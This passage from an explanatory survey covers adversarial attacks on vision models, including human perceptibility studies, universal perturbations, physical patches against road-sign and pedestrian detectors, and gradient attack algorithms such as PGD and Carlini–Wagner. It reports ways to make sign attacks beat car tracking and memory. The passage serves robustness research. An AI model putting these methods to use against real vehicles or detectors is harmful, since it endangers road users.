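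Sen and colleagues found that Wasserstein distance, SSIM and distances between a network's internal features also failed. The L3 norm came closest of the measures they tried, though with a lot of scatter. From their figures, the median L1 norm at which people noticed a one-step gradient attack on the panda works out at about 4/255 per colour value, compared with 9.5/255 for a uniform shift of all values towards mid-grey.

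### The case for keeping norms

Researchers still use norms despite this evidence because norms have uses other than predicting what people see. Two laboratories that test against L∞ perturbations of 8/255 are testing against the same set of images, and Shirian and colleagues cite reproducible comparison as the convention's merit. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, adds that norms are convenient to implement and to study mathematically.

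A norm also makes it possible to prove robustness. In the linear model from earlier, an image with a score of 3 is safe from every perturbation within 8/255. Some methods give similar guarantees for some deep networks, although in 2019 Assion and colleagues considered these methods unable to handle segmentation or detection. Nobody can prove the same for "all changes a person would overlook", because that set has no precise definition.

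Goodfellow also argues that limiting some norms preserves the correct label better than limiting others. In one comparison of handwritten digits, a 7 and a 9 were 3.21 apart in L2. Changing each of the 7's 784 pixels by 0.115 gives the same L2 distance but leaves a slightly noisy 7. The L∞ distance is much larger for the 9 (0.996) than for the noisy 7 (0.115). Goodfellow concedes that L0 and L1 can do better in other examples.

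The critics' best reply is that attackers have no reason to stay within a norm bound. Assion and colleagues make this point, and the rotated images support it, since a guarantee for L∞ doesn't cover a picture turned by a few degrees. The two sides are mostly defending different claims. A norm is a sound basis for comparing models on a fixed task, but it can't show that a perturbation is invisible or that a model is safe from other kinds of change, so some researchers test with several norms.

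### Newer tests with human observers

Later studies tested the budgets now in use by asking people whether an image had been tampered with. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), 330 people judged photographs of birds after seeing examples of what to look for. Few noticed perturbations of 1/255 or 2/255. Most noticed them at 4/255, and over 80% did at 8/255.

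*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) tests perturbations that people could add to their own portraits to stop an image generator from learning their faces. Volunteers asked to pick the altered photograph from a pair did no better than chance (50%) at 4/255 and were right 60.8% of the time at 8/255. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), which attacks vision-language models, participants flagged 27.4% of the altered images at 8/255 and 42% at 16/255.

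The three studies used different pictures, attacks and questions, so their percentages aren't directly comparable. But the last study also ran a test that kept the budget at 16/255 and changed only the attack. Ten people looked at 40 altered images, believing that half were clean, and had to pick the 20 most suspicious. They picked 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. A claim that "8/255 is imperceptible" is therefore incomplete without the attack and the kind of picture.

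Attacks without a norm have no perturbation budget, so only such tests can support the claim that they are inconspicuous. Fazlija and colleagues ran the largest one, with 346 participants and the six colour and diffusion attacks described above. Each participant rated 50 real and 50 altered photographs on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). The researchers counted an attack as imperceptible if the average ratings for real and altered photographs differed by no more than 0.2.

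| Attack | Kind | Average rating, altered | Average rating, real | Success against the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | Diffusion | −0.52 | 0.59 | 8% |
| SemanticAdv | Colour | −1.06 | 0.92 | 14% |
| ACA | Diffusion | −1.16 | 0.72 | 43% |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | −1.39 | 1.00 | 45% |
| cAdv | Colour | −1.67 | 0.92 | 31% |
| Natural Color Fool | Colour | −1.69 | 1.03 | 92% |

Every attack failed by a wide margin. The attack that was most successful against the model was also the most obvious to people. SemanticAdv, the simplest attack, was rated better than four of the other five. ACA often produced what was effectively a new picture that only vaguely resembled the original.

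The victim in this study was an adversarially trained network, which probably forced the attacks to make larger changes than an ordinary network would have. This may help explain a milder result in *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), where eight people took DiffAttack's images for originals 57% of the time, compared with 91.5% for clean images. Searching a latent space, as DiffAttack does, evidently doesn't guarantee a natural look. The paper's own attack also searches one, but its images were taken for originals only 19% of the time, about the same as for one of the ordinary pixel attacks in the comparison.

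Automatic scores matched the participants' ratings poorly. Natural Color Fool ranked first when Fazlija and colleagues combined eight common image-quality measures. The best single measure, TOPIQ, rarely correlated above 0.3 with the human ratings. The vision-language model GPT-4o did better as a rough filter. It marked about 90% of the altered images from four of the attacks as modified, but only 29% of those from AdvPP.

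### When the output has to look right

All these measures compare the image before and after the perturbation. Assion and colleagues add a kind of imperceptibility that concerns the model's output, which should not look odd to a person watching it. A perturbation can be imperceptible in one sense but not the other. For example, a perturbation too faint to see may make a segmentation network report patches of sky in the middle of a road, which anyone looking at the display would recognize as wrong. A conspicuous change to the image may go unnoticed if nobody looks at the camera's images and the network's output shows a plausible street.

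Output plausibility can't be calculated from δ alone, because it depends on the model and the scene. Assion and colleagues offer no formula for it. In practice the attacker chooses a plausible target output, as with the dynamic and confusing targets described earlier. An attacker on an ordinary classifier can similarly choose a plausible wrong label, such as a related breed for a photograph of a dog. This restriction can make the attack harder, since the easiest wrong label to reach may not be a plausible one.

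Attackers may also have to evade software that looks for irregularities in the input, the output or the network's activations. Success is then measured by whether the software raises an alarm.

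## One image, many images and the physical world

Besides a budget, an attack has a scope, the set of images on which one perturbation must work. Assion and colleagues distinguish three kinds. A perturbation with individual scope must fool the model on one image and may fail on every other. One with contextual scope must work throughout a particular kind of situation, such as traffic on snowy days seen from most angles and distances. One with universal scope must work on a large share of the images the model is likely to receive.

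The individual, contextual and universal scopes all use the average loss from the general form of an attack, (1/N) Σ loss(F(xᵢ + δ), tᵢ), and differ only in the images x₁ to x_N. An individual scope uses one image, the contextual example uses pictures of snowy streets, and a universal scope uses a broad sample. Nobody can list every image a camera might record, so the attacker computes δ on the sample and then has to check it on other images.

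### Why a wider scope needs a larger budget

Suppose that the linear approximation holds and that the loss gradient has the same length at each of N images. The best perturbation of L2 length ε for one image points along that image's gradient. If the N gradients are at right angles to each other, this perturbation doesn't change the loss on the other images. To have the same effect on all N images, the attacker has to add up N perturbations of length ε. Their sum has length √N · ε, so the perturbation for 100 images must be ten times as long as the perturbation for one.

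The budget that a universal perturbation needs depends on how much the gradients at different images have in common. If all the gradients point the same way, one perturbation works on every image without a larger budget than a single image would need. No small perturbation works on two images whose gradients point in opposite directions.

### Universal perturbations

In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found that the perturbations that fool a model on different images have a lot in common. Their method builds a single perturbation, δ, image by image. If the current δ doesn't change the label the model gives an image, the method finds the smallest further change that does, adds it to δ, and brings the total back within the size limit. It goes through the images repeatedly until δ changes enough labels.

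Each perturbation was computed from 10,000 ImageNet training images, ten per class, and could change each colour value by at most 10/255. On 50,000 other images, the perturbations for six networks changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the predicted labels, including labels that were already wrong. Even a perturbation computed from 500 images, fewer than one per class, changed over 30% of the labels on new images.

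A second experiment shows how much larger a perturbation has to be to work on many images instead of one. It limited perturbations to an L2 length of 2,000, with pixel values from 0 to 255, which is 4% of the length of an average image. A universal perturbation of this length changed one network's labels for 85% of images, while random noise of the same length changed 10%. The reported figures imply that the smallest successful perturbation for a single image has a length of about 50, so the universal one was about 40 times as long. Random noise would need a length of about 20,000, or 400 times that of the single-image perturbation. A universal perturbation would need about the same length as random noise if the gradients at different images were unrelated.

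To test this explanation, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the smallest perturbation for each of many images and looked for the directions these perturbations shared. A random mixture of the 100 leading directions changed 38% of the labels on other images, almost four times as many as ordinary noise.

A perturbation computed on the network VGG-19 also transferred to the five other networks, changing between 53.6% and 73.5% of the labels on each. Retraining one network on images that included universal perturbations helped only a little. After five more rounds of training, a newly computed perturbation changed 76.2% of its labels, down from 93.7%. A second retraining brought no further improvement.

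Those networks are now old, but the idea has spread well beyond them. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes later methods that need only a few images, or no data at all. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites universal attacks on detection and segmentation, and concludes that universality is a fundamental property of adversarial examples rather than a quirk of particular architectures. Even if that is right, one perturbation won't necessarily work on every architecture. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) cites several studies in which universal perturbations designed for convolutional networks had limitations on vision transformers, a newer design that divides the image into patches and relates them to one another.

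*LAMP* (2026) attacks multimodal language models that receive several images at once. Its universal perturbations succeeded about 70% of the time under each of two defences, while an earlier attack succeeded 56% of the time under one of them.

### What the attacker can reach

In the attacks so far, the attacker can set every pixel value in the image file, so the admissible set A contains every δ that keeps all values of x + δ between 0 and 1. Assion and colleagues list two further constraints on the input, and each changes A.

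An attacker may control only part of the picture. Let m be a mask with 1 at each value inside the region and 0 elsewhere, and let p be the pattern that the attacker wants to show there. Then

δ = m ⊙ (p − x),

where ⊙ means: multiply matching entries. Outside the region δ is zero, and inside it the pattern replaces the image. A patch of 50 × 50 pixels covers about 5% of a 224 × 224 photograph and leaves the attacker 7,500 of the 150,528 values. In exchange, patch attacks normally drop the limit on how far each value may move, so the patch can be as garish as the attacker likes.

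An attacker who can only place objects in front of the camera chooses a pattern for a real surface rather than δ itself. The light, the distance and the camera then determine the resulting pixels. The admissible set contains only the changes that some printable pattern can cause, and it differs in every frame. Faint static of 8/255 is likely to disappear among printing errors and camera noise, and *The Outline of Deception* (2025) notes that physical attacks typically need much larger perturbations than digital ones. Many attacks add penalties to the loss for colours that printers reproduce badly and for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

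### Expectation over transformation

A pattern that works in one photograph often stops working when the camera moves. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by including the movement in the search. Their method, expectation over transformation, repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch of random viewing conditions, such as the camera's distance, the object's rotation, the brightness, camera noise and errors in the printed colours.
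2. Simulate how the object with its current pattern would look under each condition.
3. Compute the loss for each simulated view. Backpropagation through the simulation gives the gradient of that loss with respect to the pattern.
4. Average the gradients and adjust the pattern slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss.
5. Draw new conditions and continue.

For a batch of K conditions, with transformations T₁ to T_K, the attacker lowers

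(1/K) Σ loss(F(Tₖ(x + δ)), t).

This is the scope formula with the images x₁ to x_N replaced by views Tₖ(x) of one object, which together define a contextual scope. Athalye and colleagues treat rendering as a linear operation plus a fixed background, so Tₖ(x + δ) = Tₖ(x) + Mₖδ, where the matrix Mₖ describes how the viewing condition changes the pattern. The formula differs from the one for universal perturbations in Mₖ, because a pattern on an object turns, shrinks and darkens with the object, while a universal perturbation stays fixed to the pixel grid in every image.

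Universality across images and robustness to transformations do not imply each other. In preliminary experiments by Athalye and colleagues, universal perturbations were not inherently robust to transformations. Designing a patch that works in any scene and from any angle therefore requires averaging over both images and viewing conditions.

The budget argument also applies to transformations. A perturbation that only has to work under rotations of up to 30° can be smaller than one that must also work under shifts and changes in size. At the extreme, no perturbation works under a transformation that replaces every pixel with a random value.

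Athalye and colleagues tested the method on flat images, simulated objects and two 3D-printed objects, choosing each target label at random. For 1,000 flat images, the network gave the target label in 96.4% of random views. For 200 pairs of a simulated object and a target label, the average was 83.4%, with wide variation. The team also took 100 photographs each of a printed turtle and a printed baseball. The network classified the turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and as a turtle in 2. It classified the baseball as an espresso in 59 and as a baseball in 10.

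These were the first 3D-printed adversarial objects, and they showed that such objects can exist. They are limited evidence about attacks on road signs, because the attackers had full access to the classifier, made only two objects, and searched over camera distances that differed by no more than a fifth. A stop sign appears to grow many times larger as a car approaches, so an attack on one would have to work over a much wider range of distances.

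### Printed patterns in front of a camera

Road signs became the standard test early on. *The Outline of Deception* credits Eykholt and colleagues with the first study of this kind, in which printed black and white stickers on signs misled a sign classifier. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving.

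Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, ran a much more detailed test. They printed 60 cm square posters meant to fool a detector, but not people, into identifying them as a particular road sign. They filmed the posters outdoors from up to 30 metres away and at several angles, and counted the frames in which the detector YOLOv5 reported the sign.

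| Light | Poster for a stop sign | Poster for a 5 km/h limit |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 85.4% | 97.7% |
| Cloudy | 74.7% | 98.8% |
| Night | 47.8% | 96.6% |

Darkness halved the success of one poster and barely affected the other. The effect of distance depended on the detector. On a sunny day, YOLOv4 reported the false stop sign in every frame within 10 metres but in only 17% of frames between 25 and 30 metres, while Faster R-CNN reported it in every frame at all distances. As the attackers intended, only 21% of the 121 people who judged the images saw a real sign in them. But the posters were still conspicuous, as only 41% thought them likely to appear in daily life.

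Results with pedestrians also depend on conditions. In *MotionPatch* (2026), a person wearing a printed pattern walked past a camera, and YOLOv5s detected them in 7.5% of frames by day and 25.4% at night. With the next best attack, the detection rate at night was 55.7%. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle, and the effect was strongest at 1 to 1.5 metres. That range may matter for a camera at a door, but it is far too short for a moving car.

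Attacks usually succeed more often in digital tests than in physical ones, because printing errors and changing light weaken them. *PBCAT* (2025), which proposes a defence, argues from this that a defence that holds up in digital tests should do at least as well in the physical world. That is reasonable for a fixed attack but less safe as a general rule, because the best digital attack may not be the best physical one. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compared patches on a car's roof with patches on the ground around it. The ground patches did best in digital tests, reducing the detector's confidence that a vehicle was present by up to 85.5%. The roof patch did best outdoors, which Woo and Lee attribute to its more consistent visibility.

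Woo and Lee also added simulated weather to the search, but this did not reliably improve the patches. Averaging over more conditions helps only if the simulation resembles the conditions in which the camera will be used, and it always leaves less of the search for the other conditions.

### Tracking, memory and the rest of the vehicle

A detector's mistake matters on the road only if it changes what the vehicle does. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested five published attacks that hide stop signs. They filmed printed signs on a real road at distances of 4 to 45 metres, measured how often each detector detected them, and fed those rates into a simulated car with software for tracking, planning and control. The attacks had average success rates of 5% to 71% against the detectors. In ten runs at each speed tested,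 from 25 to 35 mph, the attacks never caused the car to run a stop sign.

The published detection rates for the most successful attack, on the detector YOLOv2, help to explain this.

| Distance | Ordinary sign detected | Attacked sign detected |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m | 0% | 0% |

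The attack's success rate of 71.2% is the average share of missed detections over nine distance ranges. But YOLOv2 can't detect any stop sign beyond 20 metres, so an ordinary sign would score about 66% by the same measure. The stickers made a difference only within 10 metres. A car travelling at 25 mph needs about that distance to stop when braking hard at 6 m/s², so it must already be braking by then.

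Tracking also helps the car, because it links detections from frame to frame and drops an object only after several misses in a row. Wang, Luo and colleagues compared settings that require 5, 6 or 40 misses. If an attack hides the sign in 90% of frames, and each frame is independent of the others, the chance of missing the sign in a particular run of six frames is 53%, and in a particular run of 40 it is 1.5%. In practice, neighbouring frames look alike, so misses come in runs, which favours the attacker.

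An attacker who knows about braking and tracking can succeed much more often. Wang, Luo and colleagues redesigned the attacks to focus on the distances at which the car still has time to stop, and the car ran the sign in about 70% of runs on average. Part of the improvement came from designing for a narrower range of sign sizes. In a separate simulation, a patch designed for a narrow range hid the sign 70.5% of the time on average, compared with 51.9% for a wide range. Between 10 and 15 metres, the figures were 68.3% and 0%. The original attacks' failure is therefore weak evidence that such cars are safe.

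Attacks that transfer between models may still fail on commercial cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published hiding attacks on four recent car models, without access to the cars' software. Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate model, 2 worked (6.67%), whereas the original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for transfer between models. Both successes were against stop signs on the same car, and each worked in all three runs. Every test took place in sunshine at 5 mph, which gave the cars an unusually long time to see each sign.

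Three of the four cars also remembered signs. After seeing a sign for one second, they kept it in memory for at least a minute after the researchers had hidden it, until the car passed the spot. A hiding attack then has to succeed every time the car could detect the sign, while an attack that makes a false sign appear has to succeed only once. If a car has n independent chances to detect a sign and the attack succeeds on each with probability q, the overall chances are

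hiding: qⁿ, appearing: 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With five chances and q = 0.5, hiding attacks succeed 3% of the time and appearing attacks 97%. This fits the results of Ma and colleagues, who drove two production cars past their posters ten times in each arrangement. The cars displayed the false sign in 97% of the runs. The tests differ in their attacks and cars as well as their aims, so memory may not explain the whole gap.

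The software that turns a model's output into steering can also block an attack. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested patches in the driving simulator CARLA on three complete driving systems that other researchers had entered in a public competition. Patches designed to stop the car worked on all three. The paper reports steering results for two of the systems, and in both, patches designed to steer the car off course failed even though they misled the model. One system ignores the model if its planned path differs too much from the GPS route, and its car left the lane only after the researchers switched this rule off. The other system stayed on course even with its own rule switched off, probably because of the controller that converts planned paths into steering commands.

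Wong and colleagues had full access to the models and turned off the simulator's lighting effects on the patches, both of which make an attack easier. This makes the failure of their steering attacks more convincing and the success of their stopping attacks less so. But steering attacks can work on other designs. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites a study by Sato and colleagues in which patches on the road surface caused an automated lane-centring system to leave its lane before a driver could have reacted.

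Newer planners leave more of the driving to a single model. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested universal patches against such planners on driving logs from the NAVSIM benchmark. The patches raised the planner DiffusionDrive's rate of unsafe time to collision, meaning the car came too close to hitting something, from 4.9% to 22.8%. In the one log the paper examines in detail, they never sent the car off the road or into the wrong lane. Another planner, GTRS-Dense, lost at most 3.3% of its driving score. It did much worse when the attackers could change the camera images directly, so its resistance to the patches came largely from the limits on the attacker.

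## How gradient-based attacks search for a perturbation

After choosing the loss, the size limit and the images, an attacker searches for a perturbation. Most white-box attacks do this by following the gradient of the loss to improve the perturbation step by step.

### The two problems

For an image x with correct label y and an attacker who accepts any wrong label, the fixed-budget problem is

maximise loss(F(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1,

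and the minimum-norm problem is

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ subject to label(x + δ) ≠ y and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1.

Gradients suit the fixed-budget problem because the loss normally has a slope to follow, and the attack can bring δ back if a step takes it outside the limits. In the minimum-norm problem, following the gradient of ‖δ‖ₚ only leads back to the unchanged image, and the requirement of a wrong label gives no direction. The label is constant over whole regions of image space and then jumps, so its gradient is zero everywhere except at the jumps, where it doesn't exist. Plain gradient descent therefore cannot solve the minimum-norm problem directly, as Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) explain in *AttackBench*.

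An attacker can get around this by solving the fixed-budget problem at several budgets. If an attack succeeds at 8/255 and fails at 4/255, the attacker tries 6/255 next and keeps halving the interval. Other methods replace the label with a function that has a slope, or change the budget during the search.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard fixed-budget attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) promoted in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Despite the word "descent" in its name, an untargeted PGD attack uses gradient ascent to increase the loss.

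```
input: image x, label y, budget ε, step size α, number of steps K

δ ← a random point within the budget (or 0)
best ← none
repeat K times:
    g ← gradient of loss(F(x + δ), y) with respect to the image
    d ← step direction for g               (depends on the norm)
    δ ← δ + α · d
    δ ← nearest point with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε        (projection)
    δ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x              (valid pixels)
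    if F mislabels x + δ, with the highest loss so far:
        best ← δ
return best
```

If the loss has gradient g, a step of size α in direction d raises it by about α · (g · d), so the best direction depends on how the attack measures size. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule for choosing d under each of three norms. The table applies these rules to an image with three colour values and a gradient of (0.3, −0.1, 0).

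| Norm | Rule | Direction | Rise in loss for α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | Keep only the sign of each entry | (1, −1, 0) | 0.0040 |
| L2 | Divide by the gradient's length, 0.316 | (0.95, −0.32, 0) | 0.0032 |
| L0 | Keep only the sign of the largest entry | (1, 0, 0) | 0.0030 |

Suppose the image is (0.50, 0.02, 0.90), the L∞ budget is 0.03, the step size is 0.02, and δ is currently (0.02, −0.01, 0.01). The step changes δ to (0.04, −0.03, 0.01), leaving the third entry unchanged because its gradient is zero. Projection reduces the first entry to 0.03. The second colour value would now be −0.01, which is below the valid range, so clipping raises it to 0 and δ becomes (0.03, −0.02, 0.01).

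None of the three rules depends on the overall length of the gradient, so the attacker can choose a step size without knowing how steep the loss is. Cinà and colleagues found this feature in nearly all of the best attacks they tested.

PGD starts from a random point because a search can get stuck at a local maximum, where the loss is higher than at any nearby point but not the highest within the budget. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. For each image, the runs ended at widely separated points with very similar losses. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find points with much higher loss, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks.

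The conjecture was roughly right for the networks Mądry and colleagues studied, but PGD doesn't always find the highest loss. Croce and Hein later reached higher losses on networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained, using a better rule for the step size. Runs of the same method can reach similar losses because they share a weakness.

### Other attacks as changes to PGD

| Attack | Problem | What differs from PGD |
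|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Fixed budget | One step of size ε from the original image |
| BIM | Fixed budget | No random start |
| MI-FGSM | Fixed budget | Follows a running sum of gradients |
| APGD | Fixed budget | Adapts the step size and returns to the best point |
| Carlini–Wagner | Minimum norm | A penalty replaces the budget, and new variables replace clipping |
| DeepFool | Minimum norm | Steps to an estimated decision boundary |
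| FAB | Minimum norm | As DeepFool, with a pull towards the original image |
| DDN, FMN | Minimum norm | The budget shrinks and grows during the search |
| σ-zero | Minimum norm | A smooth formula replaces the count of changed values |

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step, and the basic iterative method (BIM) repeats it in smaller steps. Repetition matters most for hard targets. Carlini and Wagner tried to make an ImageNet network assign a randomly chosen label to each of 1,000 photographs. FGSM succeeded on 2% of them, even though the attacker could try different values of ε, while BIM succeeded on 99%.

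MI-FGSM adds momentum by keeping a running sum m of scaled gradients. At each step, it replaces m with μ · m + g/‖g‖₁, where μ sets how much of the past sum to keep, and then moves each colour value by α in the direction of the sign of its entry in m. For example, if μ is 1 and one colour value has scaled gradients of 0.3 and then −0.1, its sum at the second step is 0.2, so MI-FGSM increases the value again, whereas plain PGD would decrease it.

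APGD (Auto-PGD), by Croce and Hein, addresses three weaknesses of PGD, which uses a fixed step size, doesn't adapt to the number of steps available, and doesn't react when progress stops. APGD starts with a step size of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole permitted range at once, and mixes a quarter of the previous move into each new one. The attacker chooses only the number of steps, which determines when APGD checks its progress. In a run of 100 steps, it checks after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each check, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the step size was unchanged at the last check and the best loss hasn't improved since. After halving, it continues from the best point found so far.

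Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 defended models. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD found a lower robust accuracy than the best of the six on 32 models. The average gain was small. APGD left 54.00% of images correctly classified, and the most successful version of PGD left 54.84%. APGD's main benefit is that users don't have to tune the step size for each new model. It did worse mainly on models with masked gradients, where very large fixed steps worked best.

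### Steps that never settle

A sign step moves a colour value by the full α, however close the value is to the point where the loss is highest. Suppose α is 0.008 and the loss is highest when a value has changed by 0.010. If the current change is 0.013, the next step reduces it to 0.005 and the following step returns it to 0.013, and the change alternates between the two indefinitely.

Tao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Decaying Steps*, describe the problem differently. The sign of g equals g/|g|, so a sign step is an ordinary gradient step multiplied by α/|g|. Near a maximum, the gradient approaches zero, so the multiplier grows when it should shrink. They stop each value's multiplier from growing by setting it to the smaller of 1/|m| and the previous multiplier. If m has sizes 2, 0.5 and 4 in successive steps, the multipliers are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, and the value moves by 1,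 0.25 and 1 times α, whereas a sign step would move it by α each time.

They tested this on transfer attacks at 16/255, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate. BIM fooled Inception-v3 on 37.1% of images with two steps but on only 15.5% with twenty. With ten steps, the decaying rule raised MI-FGSM's success rate from 36.3% to 41.3% on Inception-v3 and from 59.4% to 67.2% on VGG-16, but only from 23.1% to 23.3% on one vision transformer. Adding the rule to MEF, a stronger attack, raised the success rate on most networks but lowered it from 65.3% to 58.7% on another transformer.

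We can learn little about white-box search from these results. With ten steps, BIM still fooled ResNet-50 itself on 99.7% of images, so longer searches may transfer worse because they fit the surrogate too closely. Tao and colleagues also tuned the step size of their own method while leaving the other attacks at their standard settings, which could account for part of the gain. They prove that their version of MI-FGSM approaches the maximum at a rate of 1/√T, where T is the number of steps, but the proof assumes that the loss has a single peak inside the budget, whereas Mądry and colleagues found many.

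### Searching for the smallest perturbation

Carlini and Wagner handle the minimum-norm problem by minimising size(δ) + c · f(x + δ), where the penalty f is based on the logit margin and falls to zero when the attack succeeds. The weight c has to be large enough for the attack to succeed, but a larger value makes the perturbation bigger than necessary, so they search for the smallest c that works. In their main comparison of loss functions, this took 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 gradient steps each, or 200,000 steps per image. Most of these steps were a precaution, since 1,000 steps usually came within 5% of the best result.

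They also avoid clipping, because it interferes with optimisers that remember earlier steps. Instead of δ, the attack varies a number w for each colour value and sets

x + δ = (tanh(w) + 1)/2.

The right-hand side always lies between 0 and 1, so w can take any value without producing an invalid pixel. The expression equals 0.5 at w = 0, 0.88 at w = 1 and 0.998 at w = 3. The optimiser is Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients and adjusts the step for each variable separately. Ordinary gradient descent found equally small perturbations but took longer.

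This works well for L2, but other norms need changes. Penalising the L∞ norm reduces only the largest entry of δ while others grow, so the search oscillates between them. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold τ, and reduce τ by 10% whenever all changes are below it. For L0, they run the L2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the input value that seems to contribute least, until the attack fails. The earlier L0 attack by Papernot and colleagues instead starts with no changed values and adds the most useful pair at each step, which would mean comparing about 2³⁶ (69 billion) pairs on a typical ImageNet input.

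DeepFool treats the network as if it were linear near the current image. Let z(k) be the logit of class k and let w(k) be the gradient of z(k) − z(y). The estimated L2 distance to the boundary with class k is

(z(y) − z(k)) / ‖w(k)‖.

DeepFool picks the class with the nearest boundary, moves that distance along w(k), and repeats the calculation until the label changes. The nearest class isn't always the one with the second-highest logit. For example, if class A's logit is 2 below the current class's and its gradient has length 4, its boundary is 0.5 away, which is closer than the boundary of a class B whose logit is only 1 below but whose gradient has length 1, putting it 1 away. Each step needs the gradients of several logits instead of a single loss, and according to Sheatsley and colleagues, researchers have largely overlooked this extra computation.

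Like DeepFool, the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) steps towards a linearised boundary, but it biases the step towards the original image and adds a backward step to stay close to that image. DeepFool has no such correction and stops once the label changes. On a small CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool's perturbations had an average L2 length of 0.85, compared with 0.17 for Carlini and Wagner's attack with the easiest target. But Carlini and Wagner's attack typically took 10 to 100 times as long as earlier L2 attacks.

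DDN (decoupling direction and norm) avoids both the penalty weight and the linearised distance. It takes PGD-like steps, but shrinks the L2 budget by a few percent whenever the current image is adversarial and increases it by the same percentage otherwise. The perturbation therefore keeps crossing the decision boundary, and the attack returns the smallest successful perturbation it found. FMN (fast minimum-norm) extends the idea to L0, L1 and L∞. Until it finds an adversarial example, it uses the loss and the gradient to estimate the distance to the boundary.

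The L0 norm poses a further difficulty because it jumps whenever a value changes from zero to anything else. σ-zero replaces it with

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ),

where σ is a small positive number. With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09, and no change counts as 0. The sum is close to the number of values with substantial changes, but it has a gradient. The attack also resets very small changes to zero during the search.

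All these attacks use only first derivatives. A second-order method also uses curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes. The full table of second derivatives has 3,072² (about 9.4 million) entries for a CIFAR-10 image and about 23 billion for a 224 × 224 photograph. Szegedy and colleagues used L-BFGS, which estimates curvature from a series of gradients without building the table. L-BFGS needs usable gradients as much as PGD does. Carlini and Wagner report that L-BFGS failed on defensively distilled networks with the cross-entropy loss but worked once they replaced the loss.

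### Keeping an L1 perturbation spread out

The L1 projection explains why L1 attacks tend to produce specks. Suppose the changes after a step are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and the budget is 0.6. To find the nearest permitted perturbation, the projection subtracts the same amount from every change, stopping at zero. Here it subtracts 0.1, which leaves 0.4, 0.2 and 0, so the smallest change disappears.

Suppose the attacker also caps each change at 0.3. Trimming the finished perturbation gives 0.3, 0.2 and 0, which leaves a sixth of the budget unused. Projecting onto both limits together gives 0.3, 0.25 and 0.05, which uses all of it. Shirian and colleagues used this joint projection in the experiments described earlier. On CIFAR-10 with a cap of 16/255, an L1 version of APGD succeeded on 92.2% of images when they applied the cap during the search and on 46.7% when they trimmed the result. For FMN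 the figures were 91.9% and 3.8%. FMN's success rate probably falls further because its perturbations barely push images across the decision boundary, so almost any trimming moves them back.

The tightest tested cap that kept at least 95% of an attack's original success ranged from 2/255 to 32/255 across the 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset. But against two networks adversarially trained on L∞ perturbations, APGD kept less than 95% of its success at every tested cap, including the loosest, 64/255. Concentrated changes are evidently more useful to an attacker when the model is trained to resist small changes everywhere.

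A cap sometimes raised the success rate. On an ImageNet vision transformer, APGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Every capped perturbation is also allowed without the cap, so the uncapped search must have missed some that would have succeeded. Repeating the search can find some of these. On a ResNet-50, using five runs instead of one raised success from 88.7% to 92.4% without a cap and from 92.7% to 94.4% with a cap of 64/255.

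### When a defence hides its gradients

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) studied defences whose design makes the gradient useless. The paper calls this obfuscated gradients, a special case of gradient masking, and distinguishes three kinds. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for example because the defence includes a step with no derivative. Stochastic gradients change from one calculation to the next because the defence uses randomness. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a long chain of computations, such as an optimisation loop that cleans the image before classification.

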